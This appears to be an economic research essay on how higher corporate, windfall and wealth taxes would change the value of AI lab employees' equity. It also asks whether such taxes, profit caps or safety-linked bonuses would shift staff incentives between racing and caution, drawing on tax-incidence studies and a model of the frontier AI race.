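Two dozen people can't show what thousands of employees think, and people who are alarmed have more reason to contact a journalist. The sources spoke anonymously, which protected their jobs but not the value of any shares they held. Shareholders don't seem to have suffered lasting harm. Anthropic's shares closed the next day about 6% below their November 20 level, but by November 30 they were well above it. Nobody can say how much the report contributed to either movement, and the sources couldn't have known how investors would react.

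Both companies replied that they were willing to accept some delay. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. An actual delay is better evidence than a promise, but it is hard to say how much money Anthropic gave up without knowing how long the delay lasted.

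An employee who opposes releasing a model doesn't necessarily want development to slow down. Staff debated keeping future frontier models inside the labs, and Anthropic objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A lab that withheld its best model would lose some sales, but it could still use the model for AI research and build the next one sooner.

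## How a tax on company profits changes the value of staff shares

Employees' shares are worth what a buyer will pay for them, which depends on the profits the buyer expects the company to keep after tax. If a government announces a higher tax on those profits, the share price should fall at once, even if the company won't owe the extra tax for years. Economists call this tax capitalisation. On simple assumptions, returning the American corporate tax rate to 35% would reduce the value of a lab's shares by about 18%. For a real lab the loss would probably be smaller, and people hired afterwards would bear little of it.

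### A stake before and after the tax

Suppose buyers expect a company to make taxable profits of P₁ next year, P₂ the year after, and so on. They discount later profits at a rate r, because a dollar next year is worth less to them than a dollar today. If the tax rate is t, the company's value is:

V = (1 − t) × [P₁ ÷ (1 + r) + P₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + P₃ ÷ (1 + r)³ + …]

The tax rate appears only outside the brackets. If the government raises it from t to t′ and nothing inside the brackets changes, the company's value is multiplied by (1 − t′) ÷ (1 − t).

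Congress cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2017. Reversing the cut would leave owners with 65 cents of each dollar of profit instead of 79, which would lower the value of their shares by nearly 18%. A $10 million stake would fall to about $8.2 million.

A windfall tax applies only to profits above a threshold. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes it among the options for American lawmakers. Suppose 60% of a lab's present value comes from profits above the threshold, and the government takes half of what remains of those profits after ordinary corporate tax. The lab loses 30% of its value, and the $10 million stake falls to $7 million. If the windfall tax instead took half of those profits before ordinary tax, with neither tax deductible from the other, owners would keep 29 cents of each dollar above the threshold, compared with 79 cents without a windfall tax,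 and the stake would fall to $6.2 million.

A windfall tax can take a larger share of a risky company's profits than its average forecast suggests. Suppose a lab is equally likely to earn $10 billion or $90 billion a year, and the tax applies to profits above $40 billion. The lab would have $50 billion of taxable profit in the good outcome and none in the bad one, so its expected taxable profit is $25 billion, or half of its expected profits. Applying the tax to the average forecast of $50 billion would give only $10 billion of taxable profit, or a fifth. Much of an AI lab's value probably comes from high-profit outcomes like the good one.

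When a share price falls, options lose a larger percentage of their value than shares do, because the price the holder pays to buy the shares stays the same. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, an 18% fall would bring the shares to about $68. For an employee with the right to buy at $60, the gain per share would fall from $23 to about $8. Most of Anthropic's staff would lose about 18%, as shareholders would, because their options have an average purchase price of $2.91.

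These calculations assume that all of the company's value comes from profits the tax can reach, that the company can deduct its costs as it pays them, and that investors expect the new rate to start immediately and last forever. They also assume that the tax surprises investors. If investors already see a one-in-four chance of a 35% rate, the share price is about 4% lower than it would be without that risk. Passing the tax would then lower the price by another 14%, while abandoning the tax would raise it by nearly 5%. The labs' valuations may already reflect some risk of this kind, because progressives in Congress were proposing taxes on AI tokens and data centres' energy before the 2026 elections, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

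### Why a lab's shares might fall by less

A company's cash doesn't depend on future profits, so a higher tax on those profits doesn't reduce it. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before its listing. Anthropic (2026) said that existing holders were selling only 23.6 million of the shares on offer, so nearly all the proceeds went to the company. The listing and the private sale to technology companies raised almost $118 billion for Anthropic before expenses. Added to the earlier cash, this would make cash about a sixth of the $1.5 trillion valuation reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). A 35% tax rate would then lower the value of the shares by about 15% instead of 18%.

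Past losses can also soften the effect. A company can usually deduct them from later profits, and each deduction is worth more when the tax rate is higher. Suppose a $500 billion lab can soon deduct $100 billion of past losses. The deduction saves it $21 billion in tax at a 21% rate and $35 billion at 35%. Raising the rate from 21% to 35% would then cut the lab's value by about 14%.

Anthropic may have few losses of this kind. Mowshowitz attributes its $80 billion paper loss in the first half of 2026 to revaluing notes it had issued, whose value rose with its share price. Such a loss does not necessarily reduce a company's tax bill. The business brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the same period.

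Labs could get larger deductions from the equity they pay their staff. American companies can generally deduct what employees receive when RSUs turn into shares or when employees exercise ordinary options. At the offer price, the gains on Anthropic's staff options and RSUs came to about $227 billion. If the company could use the whole deduction, it would save about $48 billion in tax at a 21% rate. At 35%, it would save about $65 billion, after allowing for the lower share price. The extra $17 billion is about 1% of the company's value, so it would offset little of the loss from the higher tax.

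A permanent rise in the profit tax from 21% to 35% cuts the present value of after-tax profits by about 18%, whether the company earns them next year or in ten years. If buyers discount at 10% a year, $100 of profit in ten years' time is worth $30.46 today after tax at 21%, and $25.06 after tax at 35%. A temporary rise takes less from companies whose profits are further off. A company with steady profits earns about 38% of its present value in the next five years, so its owners would lose about 7% if the 35% rate lasted five years. If a fast-growing lab expects only 10% of its value from those years, its owners would lose less than 2%.

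Investors may also doubt that a supposedly permanent tax will last. If the tax has a 10% chance of repeal each year, it has about a 35% chance of still being in force in ten years, so the expected loss on profits earned then drops from 18% to about 6%.

Governments sometimes keep a temporary tax longer than they promised. Britain raised its 2022 levy on oil and gas profits from 25% to 35% and later extended it to the end of the decade. Spain approved a windfall tax on banks for 2023 and 2024, then enacted a new version in December 2024, according to the Tax Foundation. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says companies are right to suspect that a windfall tax will return. Investors who share that suspicion will mark shares down by more than the tax's official duration would justify.

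A lab could also move profits abroad, for example by having a subsidiary in a low-tax country own its software and charge the American company for using it. If 40% of the lab's value came from profits not taxed at the higher rate, the loss in share value would fall to about 11%. The 2017 tax law included a minimum tax on some foreign income, which makes this tactic less effective.

These effects can add up. In this table, each row applies to a $10 million stake and a rise in the tax rate from 21% to 35%:

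| Situation | Value of the stake afterwards |
|---|---|
| All value comes from taxed profits, and the tax is permanent | $8.2 million |
| A sixth of the company's value is cash | $8.5 million |
| 40% of its value comes from profits out of reach abroad | $8.9 million |
| The tax lasts five years, which provide 10% of its value | $9.8 million |
| A sixth is cash, 40% of the rest is out of reach, and investors expect half the usual effect because of possible repeal | $9.6 million |

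Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax on AI companies' stock, which would not depend on their profits. His bill would require the largest companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). If each company issued new shares to the fund until the fund owned half the company, the $10 million stake would fall to $5 million, regardless of past losses, foreign subsidiaries or doubts about repeal.

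### When the old cap would have absorbed the tax

The cap on OpenAI's old profit participation units (PPUs) could have protected some holders from a profits tax completely. Without a cap, a $2 million grant in a company that has grown thirtyfold would be worth $60 million, and a 35% rate would reduce it to about $49 million. With the unconfirmed tenfold cap, the grant would be worth $20 million both before and after the tax, because the company would still be worth almost 25 times its original value, well above the cap.

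The tax rate would have to reach about 74% before this holder lost anything. Below that rate, the whole cost would fall on the owner of the profits above the cap, which at OpenAI was the nonprofit. This assumes that the company's growth is secure. If its value could later fall below ten times the original, the tax would make a loss more likely. When OpenAI replaced PPUs with ordinary stock, it exposed its staff to profits taxes from which the caps might have shielded some of its earliest employees.

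### Who bears the loss

The loss falls on whoever owns the shares when investors learn of the tax. If an owner sold the day before, she keeps the old price and her buyer takes the loss. People who buy after the news pay less, so they can expect a normal return even though the company will pay the higher tax for as long as they own the shares.

A new recruit is in much the same position as the later buyer, because labs set the size of a grant in dollars. Suppose a lab's shares cost $100 before the tax and about $82 afterwards. A recruit offered $2 million in shares would receive 20,000 before the tax and about 24,300 afterwards. If the lab's value then doubles, she gains $2 million either way.

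Her colleague who joined a year earlier was also offered $2 million, but the lab converted it into 20,000 shares when it made the grant. Those shares, including the ones that haven't vested yet, are now worth about $1.65 million. The recruit's extra shares also dilute his stake slightly. If a lab gives staff new shares worth 2% of the company each year, it would have to give them about 2.4% after an 18% fall in its value to keep the dollar amount the same.

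The lab could give him more shares to make up for the loss, as it might after any large fall in its share price. It would have the strongest reason to do so if a rival not subject to the tax were trying to hire him. Giving him more shares would shift part of his loss to other shareholders.

In basic theory, a tax on profits gives the lab little reason to offer new recruits less, because pay is deductible. If a researcher adds $10 million to pre-tax profits and costs $6 million, the lab keeps $3.2 million after tax at 21% and $2.6 million at 35%. At either rate, it gains by hiring her for anything less than $10 million. But companies with large profits may share some of them with their staff, and a tax reduces the amount left to share, so it could still lower offers.

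### What share prices have done

The closest test is the 2017 tax cut, which lowered the federal corporate rate by the same 14 percentage points. *Unequal Rewards to Firms* (Wagner, Zeckhauser and Ziegler, 2018) studied about 1,460 listed American companies between November 2, when the bill was introduced in the House, and December 22, when it became law. A company that had been paying a lot of tax had more to gain from the cut, so its shares should have risen more than those of a company that paid little.

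Shares of companies with higher effective tax rates did gain more, but only slightly. For each extra percentage point of a company's effective tax rate, the share of its profits it actually paid in tax, its shares gained 0.039 percentage points more, after adjusting for market movements. Shares in a company paying 35% would therefore have gained about 0.4 points more than shares in one paying 25%. If the cut had reduced both companies' tax bills by 40%, in line with the headline rate, the formula would give a gap of about 8 points.

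Most of the difference probably comes from timing. Investors had expected lower taxes since Donald Trump's election a year earlier, so much of the effect was already in share prices before the bill moved through Congress. Nearly all the gain for highly taxed companies came on two days, the day the House bill appeared and the first trading day after the Senate passed its version. This is consistent with prices responding to changes in expectations. The estimate is also imprecise, and one year's tax payments only roughly indicate what a company will pay in future.

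The study covered only profitable companies, so it can't show how a loss-making lab's shares would respond. However, Wagner and colleagues describe their earlier research on the months after the election, when companies with large past losses to deduct did worse than others. A lower tax rate would make those deductions less valuable. By the same reasoning, a higher rate would make them more valuable and partly protect the company's owners.

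Share prices can also take a long time to adjust fully. Wagner, Zeckhauser and Ziegler (2020) found in *The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* that the law cut the typical company's effective tax rate from 31.7% to 20.8%, but 15% of companies paid a higher rate afterwards. Investors could price in the obvious effects while Congress debated the bill, but they priced in the full effects only the next year, once companies had published their accounts. A tax on AI labs would be at least as hard to assess, since nobody knows how much profit they will make or where they will report it.

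Britain's Energy Profits Levy is a more direct example of a windfall tax. The government announced it in May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, and charged an extra 25% on profits from extracting British oil and gas. *When Windfall Taxes Create Market Headwinds* (Simpson and Allee, 2024) summarises a study that Allee and three co-authors made of 27 listed companies that had to pay the levy. The announcement lowered these companies' returns by 6.0 to 7.3 percentage points compared with companies outside the levy, a total loss of between $2.2 billion and $3.2 billion.

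A permanent 25% levy on all of a company's profits would have cut its value by at least a quarter. The actual fall was much smaller, presumably because many of the companies also earned money elsewhere and investors didn't expect the levy to last. Companies could also reduce the tax by investing. According to the abstract of *Market-based oil spill (overs)*, the fall was concentrated among large and more profitable companies.

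Allee and his co-authors found no evidence that the companies avoided the levy. An AI lab might find avoidance easier because software licences, unlike oil fields, can be moved. But the levy also lowered the share prices of energy companies that didn't have to pay it, possibly because investors worried about further government action. A windfall tax on one AI lab could similarly reduce the value of staff shares at others.

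Investors responded similarly when a government unexpectedly announced a windfall tax on banks in August 2023. De Vito, Pancotto and colleagues (2023) found in *Don’t go on holiday in august!* that bank shares fell, and fell more for banks with more to pay. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size is much less certain for companies whose profits lie mostly in the future.

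### What tax cuts did to pay

A tax on company profits could also reduce employees' pay. *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers' Earnings* (Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues, 2026) uses American tax records from 2013 to 2019 to study who gained from the 2017 tax cut. It compares C corporations with S corporations of similar size in the same industries. C corporations pay tax on their own profits, and their top rate fell from 35% to 21%. S corporations pass their profits to their owners, who pay the tax on them and received a smaller cut.

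Owners received 60% of the gains, executives 8% and other highly paid workers 32%. Low-paid workers received nothing. Pay changed as follows at C corporations, compared with S corporations:

| Group | Change in annual pay |
|---|---|
| Five highest-paid people at the company | +2.6% |
| Worker paid more than 95% of colleagues | +1.2% |
| Median worker | No clear change |

Pay near the top rose by 2.0% among employees who stayed at the same company throughout the period, but by a statistically insignificant 0.2% among new hires. Kennedy and colleagues think companies were probably sharing their higher profits with established staff, though they call the evidence suggestive. Share grants would produce the same division between existing and new employees, but here it arose through pay.

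If a tax rise worked like a cut in reverse, their estimates imply that going from 21% to 35% would lower pay near the top of a company by about 4%, and executives' pay by about 9%. An established researcher earning $500,000 would lose about $20,000 a year in salary. By the simple formula, she would also lose about $1.8 million on a $10 million stake, so the tax would affect her far more through her shares than through her salary.

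A tax rise may not have the opposite effect on pay, because companies can find it easier to raise pay than to cut it. The main sample also left out publicly traded companies and the very largest firms, which makes it a poor match for AI labs, although the results held up when Kennedy and colleagues added public companies. The valuation formula assumes that a tax doesn't change pre-tax profits, but after the tax cut, investment grew at C corporations and their pre-tax operating profits rose by 2.3% compared with S corporations. A tax rise might therefore shrink a lab's pre-tax profits as well as take a larger fraction of them, in which case its shares would fall by somewhat more than the formula implies.

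*Corporate Tax Breaks and Executive Compensation* (Ohrn, 2022) examines how two American tax breaks, one for investment in equipment and one for domestic manufacturing, affected executive pay at large public companies. For every dollar a company saved in tax, the combined pay of its five best-paid executives rose by 17 to 25 cents. The manufacturing break raised their pay by 4.2% for each percentage point it took off the company's effective tax rate.

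Those figures can't apply to a lab in proportion, because if a tax cost the lab $10 billion a year, its top five people would have to lose around $2 billion a year between them. Ohrn's explanation for the link is more useful than its size. He concluded that powerful executives were taking part of the tax savings for themselves. Better company performance explained little of the increase in pay, and companies with strong oversight showed no effect. If companies had been using the money to compete for talent, the gains would have been concentrated among newly hired executives, and they weren't.

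Anthropic's founders have a great deal of power over their company, but each holds about $20 billion of its shares, so their pay hardly matters to them. A profits tax would affect them, and most lab employees, mainly by changing the value of the shares they already own.

### A tax compared with ordinary swings

Lab valuations often change by more than even a large profits tax would change them. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Excluding $122 billion of new money from investors, the increase was 46%.

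Anthropic grew faster. Its valuation rose from $183 billion in December 2025, when Fortune (2026) put it on the cover, to $965 billion by the following May. After allowing for the new money it raised, each share was worth roughly four and a half times as much. At that rate of growth, the shares would have recovered from an 18% fall in about a month.

These are the effects on a stake worth $10 million at the start of each period, ignoring other dilution:

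| Event | Change in the stake |
|---|---|
| Corporate tax rate rises from 21% to 35%, on the simple formula | −$1.8 million |
| 50% windfall tax in the first example | −$3 million |
| A fall like the one after Britain's levy | −$0.6 million to −$0.7 million |
| Anthropic, late 2025 to May 2026 | About +$35 million |
| OpenAI, October 2025 to March 2026 | +$4.6 million |
| Anthropic, first trade to its low the following week | −$3.4 million |
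| Anthropic, November 25 to December 2, 2026 | +$3.5 million |

Expectations moved just as much before Anthropic listed. Its $1.5 trillion valuation was a quarter below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile lowered its target valuation for a private funding round to $1.25 trillion, still far above its $852 billion valuation.

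Even an 18% fall from the offer price, to about $68, would leave Anthropic's shares only 8% below the lowest price of their first two weeks. But a permanent tax would lower the value of an employee's shares in every outcome where the company makes a taxable profit, while ordinary price swings can go either way and some cancel out over many years. The tax would also take the most money when the company is most profitable.

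## Whether a less valuable stake would slow staff down

A higher profits tax would make employees' shares less valuable, but it would probably change few of their decisions about speed, because it would reduce the rewards for haste and for caution by the same percentage. It would matter mainly to staff who were already close to choosing caution for other reasons. A tax that fell most heavily on whichever lab won the race could have a larger effect.

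### Why a smaller stake can leave a choice unchanged

Suppose a research leader has a say in whether her lab releases a model early. She expects her shares to be worth $12 million if it does and $10 million if it waits. A tax then cuts their value by 18% in either case:

| | Early release | Waiting | Gain from early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | $12 million | $10 million | $2 million |
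| After the tax | $9.84 million | $8.2 million | $1.64 million |

The early release is still worth 20% more than waiting. If she cares only about money, she will make the same choice at any tax rate below 100%.

The tax can change her mind only if she weighs the money against something untaxed, such as public safety, her reputation or her free time. Suppose she thinks the early release is dangerous and would give up $1.8 million to prevent it. She supports the release before the tax, when it would bring her $2 million, and opposes it after the tax, when it would bring her $1.64 million. If she would give up only $1 million, she supports it either way, and if she would give up $3 million, she opposes it either way. The tax changes the decision only for people who would give up between $1.64 million and $2 million to prevent the release.

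For most employees the sums are too small to matter. The engineer who gained $100 on her shares by working late for a year would now gain $82, and the money was presumably not why she worked late. The tax could matter more to someone deciding whether to reveal a safety failure. If speaking out would have cost them $200,000 through a lower share price, it would now cost them $164,000.

A tax that makes her poorer also makes each remaining dollar matter more to her, which these changes do not account for. If her shares are all she owns and her coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1, the smaller dollar gain and the greater value of each dollar cancel out, so a 20% gain matters as much to her at $8.2 million as at $10 million. At a coefficient of 2.5, the same 20% gain would matter about 35% more after the tax, so she would have a stronger financial reason to favour the early release.

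The tax would most weaken the financial motive of someone who values every dollar equally, such as an employee who plans to give nearly all her money away.

### Why a tax on the winner's profits does more

Because it spares profits below its threshold, a windfall tax can narrow the gap between winning and coming second. Suppose an employee's stake will be worth $20 million if her lab wins, $8 million if it comes second and nothing if an accident ruins it. A careful lab has a 40% chance of winning and otherwise comes second. A racing lab has a 60% chance of winning, a 20% chance of coming second and a 20% chance of ruin. Her average outcomes are:

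| | Careful lab | Racing lab |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $12.8 million | $13.6 million |
| Tax that cuts every outcome by 18% | $10.5 million | $11.2 million |
| Tax that takes half of the winner's extra $12 million | $10.4 million | $10.0 million |

The two taxes cost an employee of the careful lab about the same, but only the tax on the winner makes caution pay better.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which labs choose how much of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. If no lab causes a catastrophe, each is worth B, and one also wins a prize, Π. A lab's expected payoff is S × D × (B + pΠ), where S is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, D is a discount for waiting and p is the lab's chance of winning the prize. The model doesn't include a tax, but one that took the same fraction of B and Π would multiply the whole payoff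 by a constant and leave every lab's best choice unchanged.

In this model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard, a measure of the risk of catastrophe, by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning. The prize's share of the industry's total value is π = Π ÷ (Π + NB). A tax on the prize alone lowers π, which makes labs more willing to wait.

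Gan's main example has three labs and a prize worth three times B, so π is one half. A tax that took two-thirds of the prize and left B unchanged would reduce π to a quarter. Gan calculates that a fall of that size would cut the share of computing that labs use for capability research from 50% to about 8%, lengthen the most dangerous stretch of development from 18 months to about 29, and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

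These numbers are only illustrative. Gan took the 75% risk from another group's scenario and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing on research. When he assumes a 25% risk instead, competition for the prize explains less of the extra danger, so taxing the prize would presumably achieve less. Each decision-maker in the model is also a whole lab, and a real windfall tax would influence founders and investors as well as staff.

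A government would also have to choose the right threshold. If it were so low that the runner-up's profits were also well above it, the tax would work more like an ordinary profits tax. If it were too high, even the winner might pay little.

Competitive people may try just as hard for a smaller prize. For *Progressive Taxation in a Tournament Economy*, Carpenter, Matthews and Tabb (2014) had people do real work, either for a fixed rate per unit or in a contest where the winner earned more. A more progressive tax reduced effort among people paid by the unit but barely affected those in the contest. Carpenter and his co-authors suggest that contestants also work for the "joy of winning". AI researchers who want to build the world's best model may feel the same way, though the experiment measured how hard people worked, not whether they would endanger others to win.

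### How staff and labs could offset a tax

An employee may want a particular sum, perhaps enough to retire or start a company. If she needs $10 million and a tax reduces the value of her shares to $8.2 million, that value must grow by 22% before she can leave. She may then stay longer and become more impatient for the lab to succeed.

People sometimes take greater risks when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who trailed their competitor in a simulated AI race chose unsafe development more often than those who led. Being behind on a savings goal may not have the same effect, but a tax that applied to only some labs could put those labs behind their rivals.

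A lab could also compensate its employees for their losses. An 18% fall in the $232 billion of equity attributed to Anthropic's staff would cost them about $42 billion. Anthropic could cover that loss by giving them new shares equal to about 3.4% of the company at its lower valuation. Employees would then gain as much from a 10% rise in the share price as they did before the tax. If Anthropic paid them in cash instead, they would be just as rich, but less of their wealth would depend on the lab.

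Employers may also widen the gap between their highest and lowest pay. Persson and Sandmo (2005), in *Taxation and Tournaments*, showed that when workers compete for promotion, this response can be strong enough that a more progressive tax makes take-home incomes more unequal. A lab could similarly offer much larger grants to the researchers it considered most important in the race.

The tax would also make it cheaper for a rival to hire staff away. If the value of an employee's unvested shares falls from $4 million to $3.28 million, a rival can replace them for $720,000 less. An untaxed rival might hire these staff to speed up. In Gan's model, if one of three labs nearly stops its capability research, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 57%, because the other two keep racing. If all three nearly stop, it falls to 6%.

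A temporary tax could even encourage a lab to spend more on research. If the rate is 50% this year, $1 billion of deductible spending on computing saves the lab $500 million in tax. If the resulting profits arrive after the rate returns to 21%, the lab keeps most of them.

### How inventors have responded to taxes

Research on inventors offers some evidence of how talented people respond to tax, because patents show where inventors live and how much they produce. *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) compared the output of American inventors who had patented since 1920 as state and federal taxes changed. When companies kept 1% more of their profits after tax, inventors who worked for companies produced about 0.5% more patents. At that rate, raising the profits tax from 21% to 35% would mean about 9% fewer patents.

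That figure probably overstates the effect of a smaller staff stake, because it combines inventors' own choices with their employers' decisions, and a company that pays more tax may have less money for research. In theory, a profits tax shouldn't change how much a company spends on research if the company can deduct all the costs and doesn't depend on its own profits for funding. Taxes have also had weaker effects since 1970. Personal taxes mattered less to inventors in states with a lot of work in their field, as California has in AI.

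At the state level, the effects of corporate taxes were larger, but they came mostly from inventors moving to other states. Such moves don't necessarily reduce the national total.

Inventors also move between countries in response to taxes, but mostly if they already live abroad. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015) studied eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000. They compared the top 1% of inventors, who almost certainly paid the top rate of income tax, with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year. They estimated that if a country raised its top rate from 40% to 46%, it would lose about 0.3% of its own top inventors but about 10% of its foreign ones. Inventors at multinational companies were more likely to take advantage of tax differences, but inventors were less sensitive to taxes in a country where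 their employer did much of its research. AI labs that employ many foreign researchers could therefore lose some to lower-tax countries, unless the labs' research depended heavily on being in one place.

People who move can also help those around them work faster. *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) used differences in state income taxes to estimate the effect of one more top inventor arriving in an American commuting area. Patenting rose by 6% among local inventors, and by 4% among those with no direct connection to the newcomer. The average area produced only about 86 patents a year, so one more researcher would make far less difference in San Francisco. But a tax that drove a group of researchers to a smaller AI centre could speed up work there.

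Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) make the strongest argument that money matters little to star inventors, in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* They linked patents to the tax records of 1.2 million American inventors and found that the top 1% earned more than 22% of all inventors' income. They then modelled how people choose careers. Someone who might make $10 million from inventing is unlikely to be put off by the prospect of making $9 million instead.

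The size of the effect depends on whether people know their chances in advance and how much they value extra money. The model gives these results for a 40% tax on inventors' earnings, compared with no tax:

| Assumption | Fall in innovation, weighted by quality |
|---|---|
| People know how good they will be | 12.5% |
| Success is mostly luck, and extra money matters less to the rich | 9.4% |
| Success is mostly luck, and every dollar matters equally | 70.5% |

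In the first case, the number of inventors falls by 48%, but most of those who choose another career would have produced little of value. The last case is closer to that of an employee who wants to donate her wealth. If she joined a lab partly to earn money for charity, a tax could influence her more than it would a colleague who wanted the money for herself.

Bell and his co-authors say they have no direct evidence for these predictions, which cover only the decision to become an inventor. A tax could still lead people to work less or move, as the patent studies suggest. But someone who is already rich and works at a leading lab seems unlikely to leave AI just because her shares have lost 18% of their value.

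### Taxes on staff themselves

Income tax already takes more from many employees' grants than a higher profits tax would. In the United States, staff owe income tax on the full value of RSUs when the company delivers the shares. Suppose an employee receives $2 million of shares, owes half in federal and state tax, and sells shares to pay it. She has $1 million left in the lab. Raising her tax rate from 50% to 60% would leave her with $800,000. That is 20% less, close to the effect of a 35% profits tax.

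An income tax applies wherever in the country an employee works, so it gives her no reason to move to a domestic rival. It also takes the same share of a grant whether the lab has been careful or fast, at least for people already in the top bracket, so it is no better at rewarding caution.

An employee owes capital gains tax when she sells shares for more than they cost her, which gives her a reason to keep them. If she sells $10 million of shares that cost her almost nothing and pays a third in tax, she has about $6.7 million to invest elsewhere. If she waits, the whole $10 million stays invested in the lab. A higher tax rate could therefore keep her wealth tied to the lab for longer, but announcing a future increase could make her sell before it takes effect.

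Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva found that capital gains taxes had no significant effect on where inventors lived after controlling for income tax. But the inventors they studied were salaried and didn't own their patents, while many employees of AI labs have most of their wealth in shares.

In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). The count was 52.8% to 47.2% when the Associated Press called the result (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). The health workers' union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028.

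That will be harder, because voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Only another public vote can reverse the ban, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Californians did agree to indefinitely extend a tax increase on incomes above $371,000, which affects far more lab employees than the billionaire tax would have.

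If Proposition 40 had passed, an Anthropic founder living in California with $20 billion of shares would have owed about $1 billion, while an employee with $10 million would have owed nothing. Even the founder would still have had almost as much to gain from racing. Assuming they had sold shares to pay the tax, a 10% rise in the share price would have been worth $1.9 billion to them instead of $2 billion. An annual tax would have a larger effect, since taking 2% of a holding every year removes about 18% of it over ten years.

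### Changing the stake without a tax

Longer holding periods would make employees wait to see how a release turned out before they could sell. Suppose an early release raises the value of an employee's shares from $10 million to $11 million, but there is a 20% chance that a serious flaw emerges within two years and cuts the price by 60%. If she can sell at once, she gains $1 million. If she must wait two years, her shares will be worth $9.68 million on average, so she would do better if the lab fixed the flaw first.

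However, a longer holding period keeps more of an employee's wealth in the lab, and criticising the lab could cost her money for years after she leaves. She would still have no financial reason to prevent harm that didn't affect the share price. A lab might also have to offer larger grants to make up for the extra risk.

Profit caps directly limit the size of the prize. In Gan's model, removing the prize would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. A cap set just above what the runner-up earns would nearly remove the prize if it applied to every lab and to investors as well as staff.

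The only lab with a profit cap would struggle to compete for staff and capital, which is one reason OpenAI gave up its own. Profits above the cap also have to go to someone. If they go to a nonprofit that controls the lab, as they did at OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors can still be tempted to race on behalf of the causes it supports. A government could take the excess, but that would amount to a 100% windfall tax, which labs would try hard to avoid.

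Pay tied to safety would reward caution without reducing anyone's shares. The research leader in the first example expected $12 million from an early release and $10 million from waiting. A $3 million bonus for waiting until independent testers had approved the model would raise the amount she expected from waiting to $13 million, giving her a financial reason to wait.

It is hard to decide what to reward. A bonus for a year without reported incidents would also reward staff for hiding them, and a bonus for passing tests would encourage staff to train models for the tests. Outside auditors could help. According to Gan, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in September 2026 to independent safety audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. But the agreement is voluntary and doesn't limit the speed of development.

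Labs might also use better safety work as a reason to go faster. When Gan raises the share of computing that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it falls to 4% if the labs also follow a common limit on research. To slow a lab down, a bonus would probably have to reward delay, which would also give staff a reason to hold back models that were safe to release.
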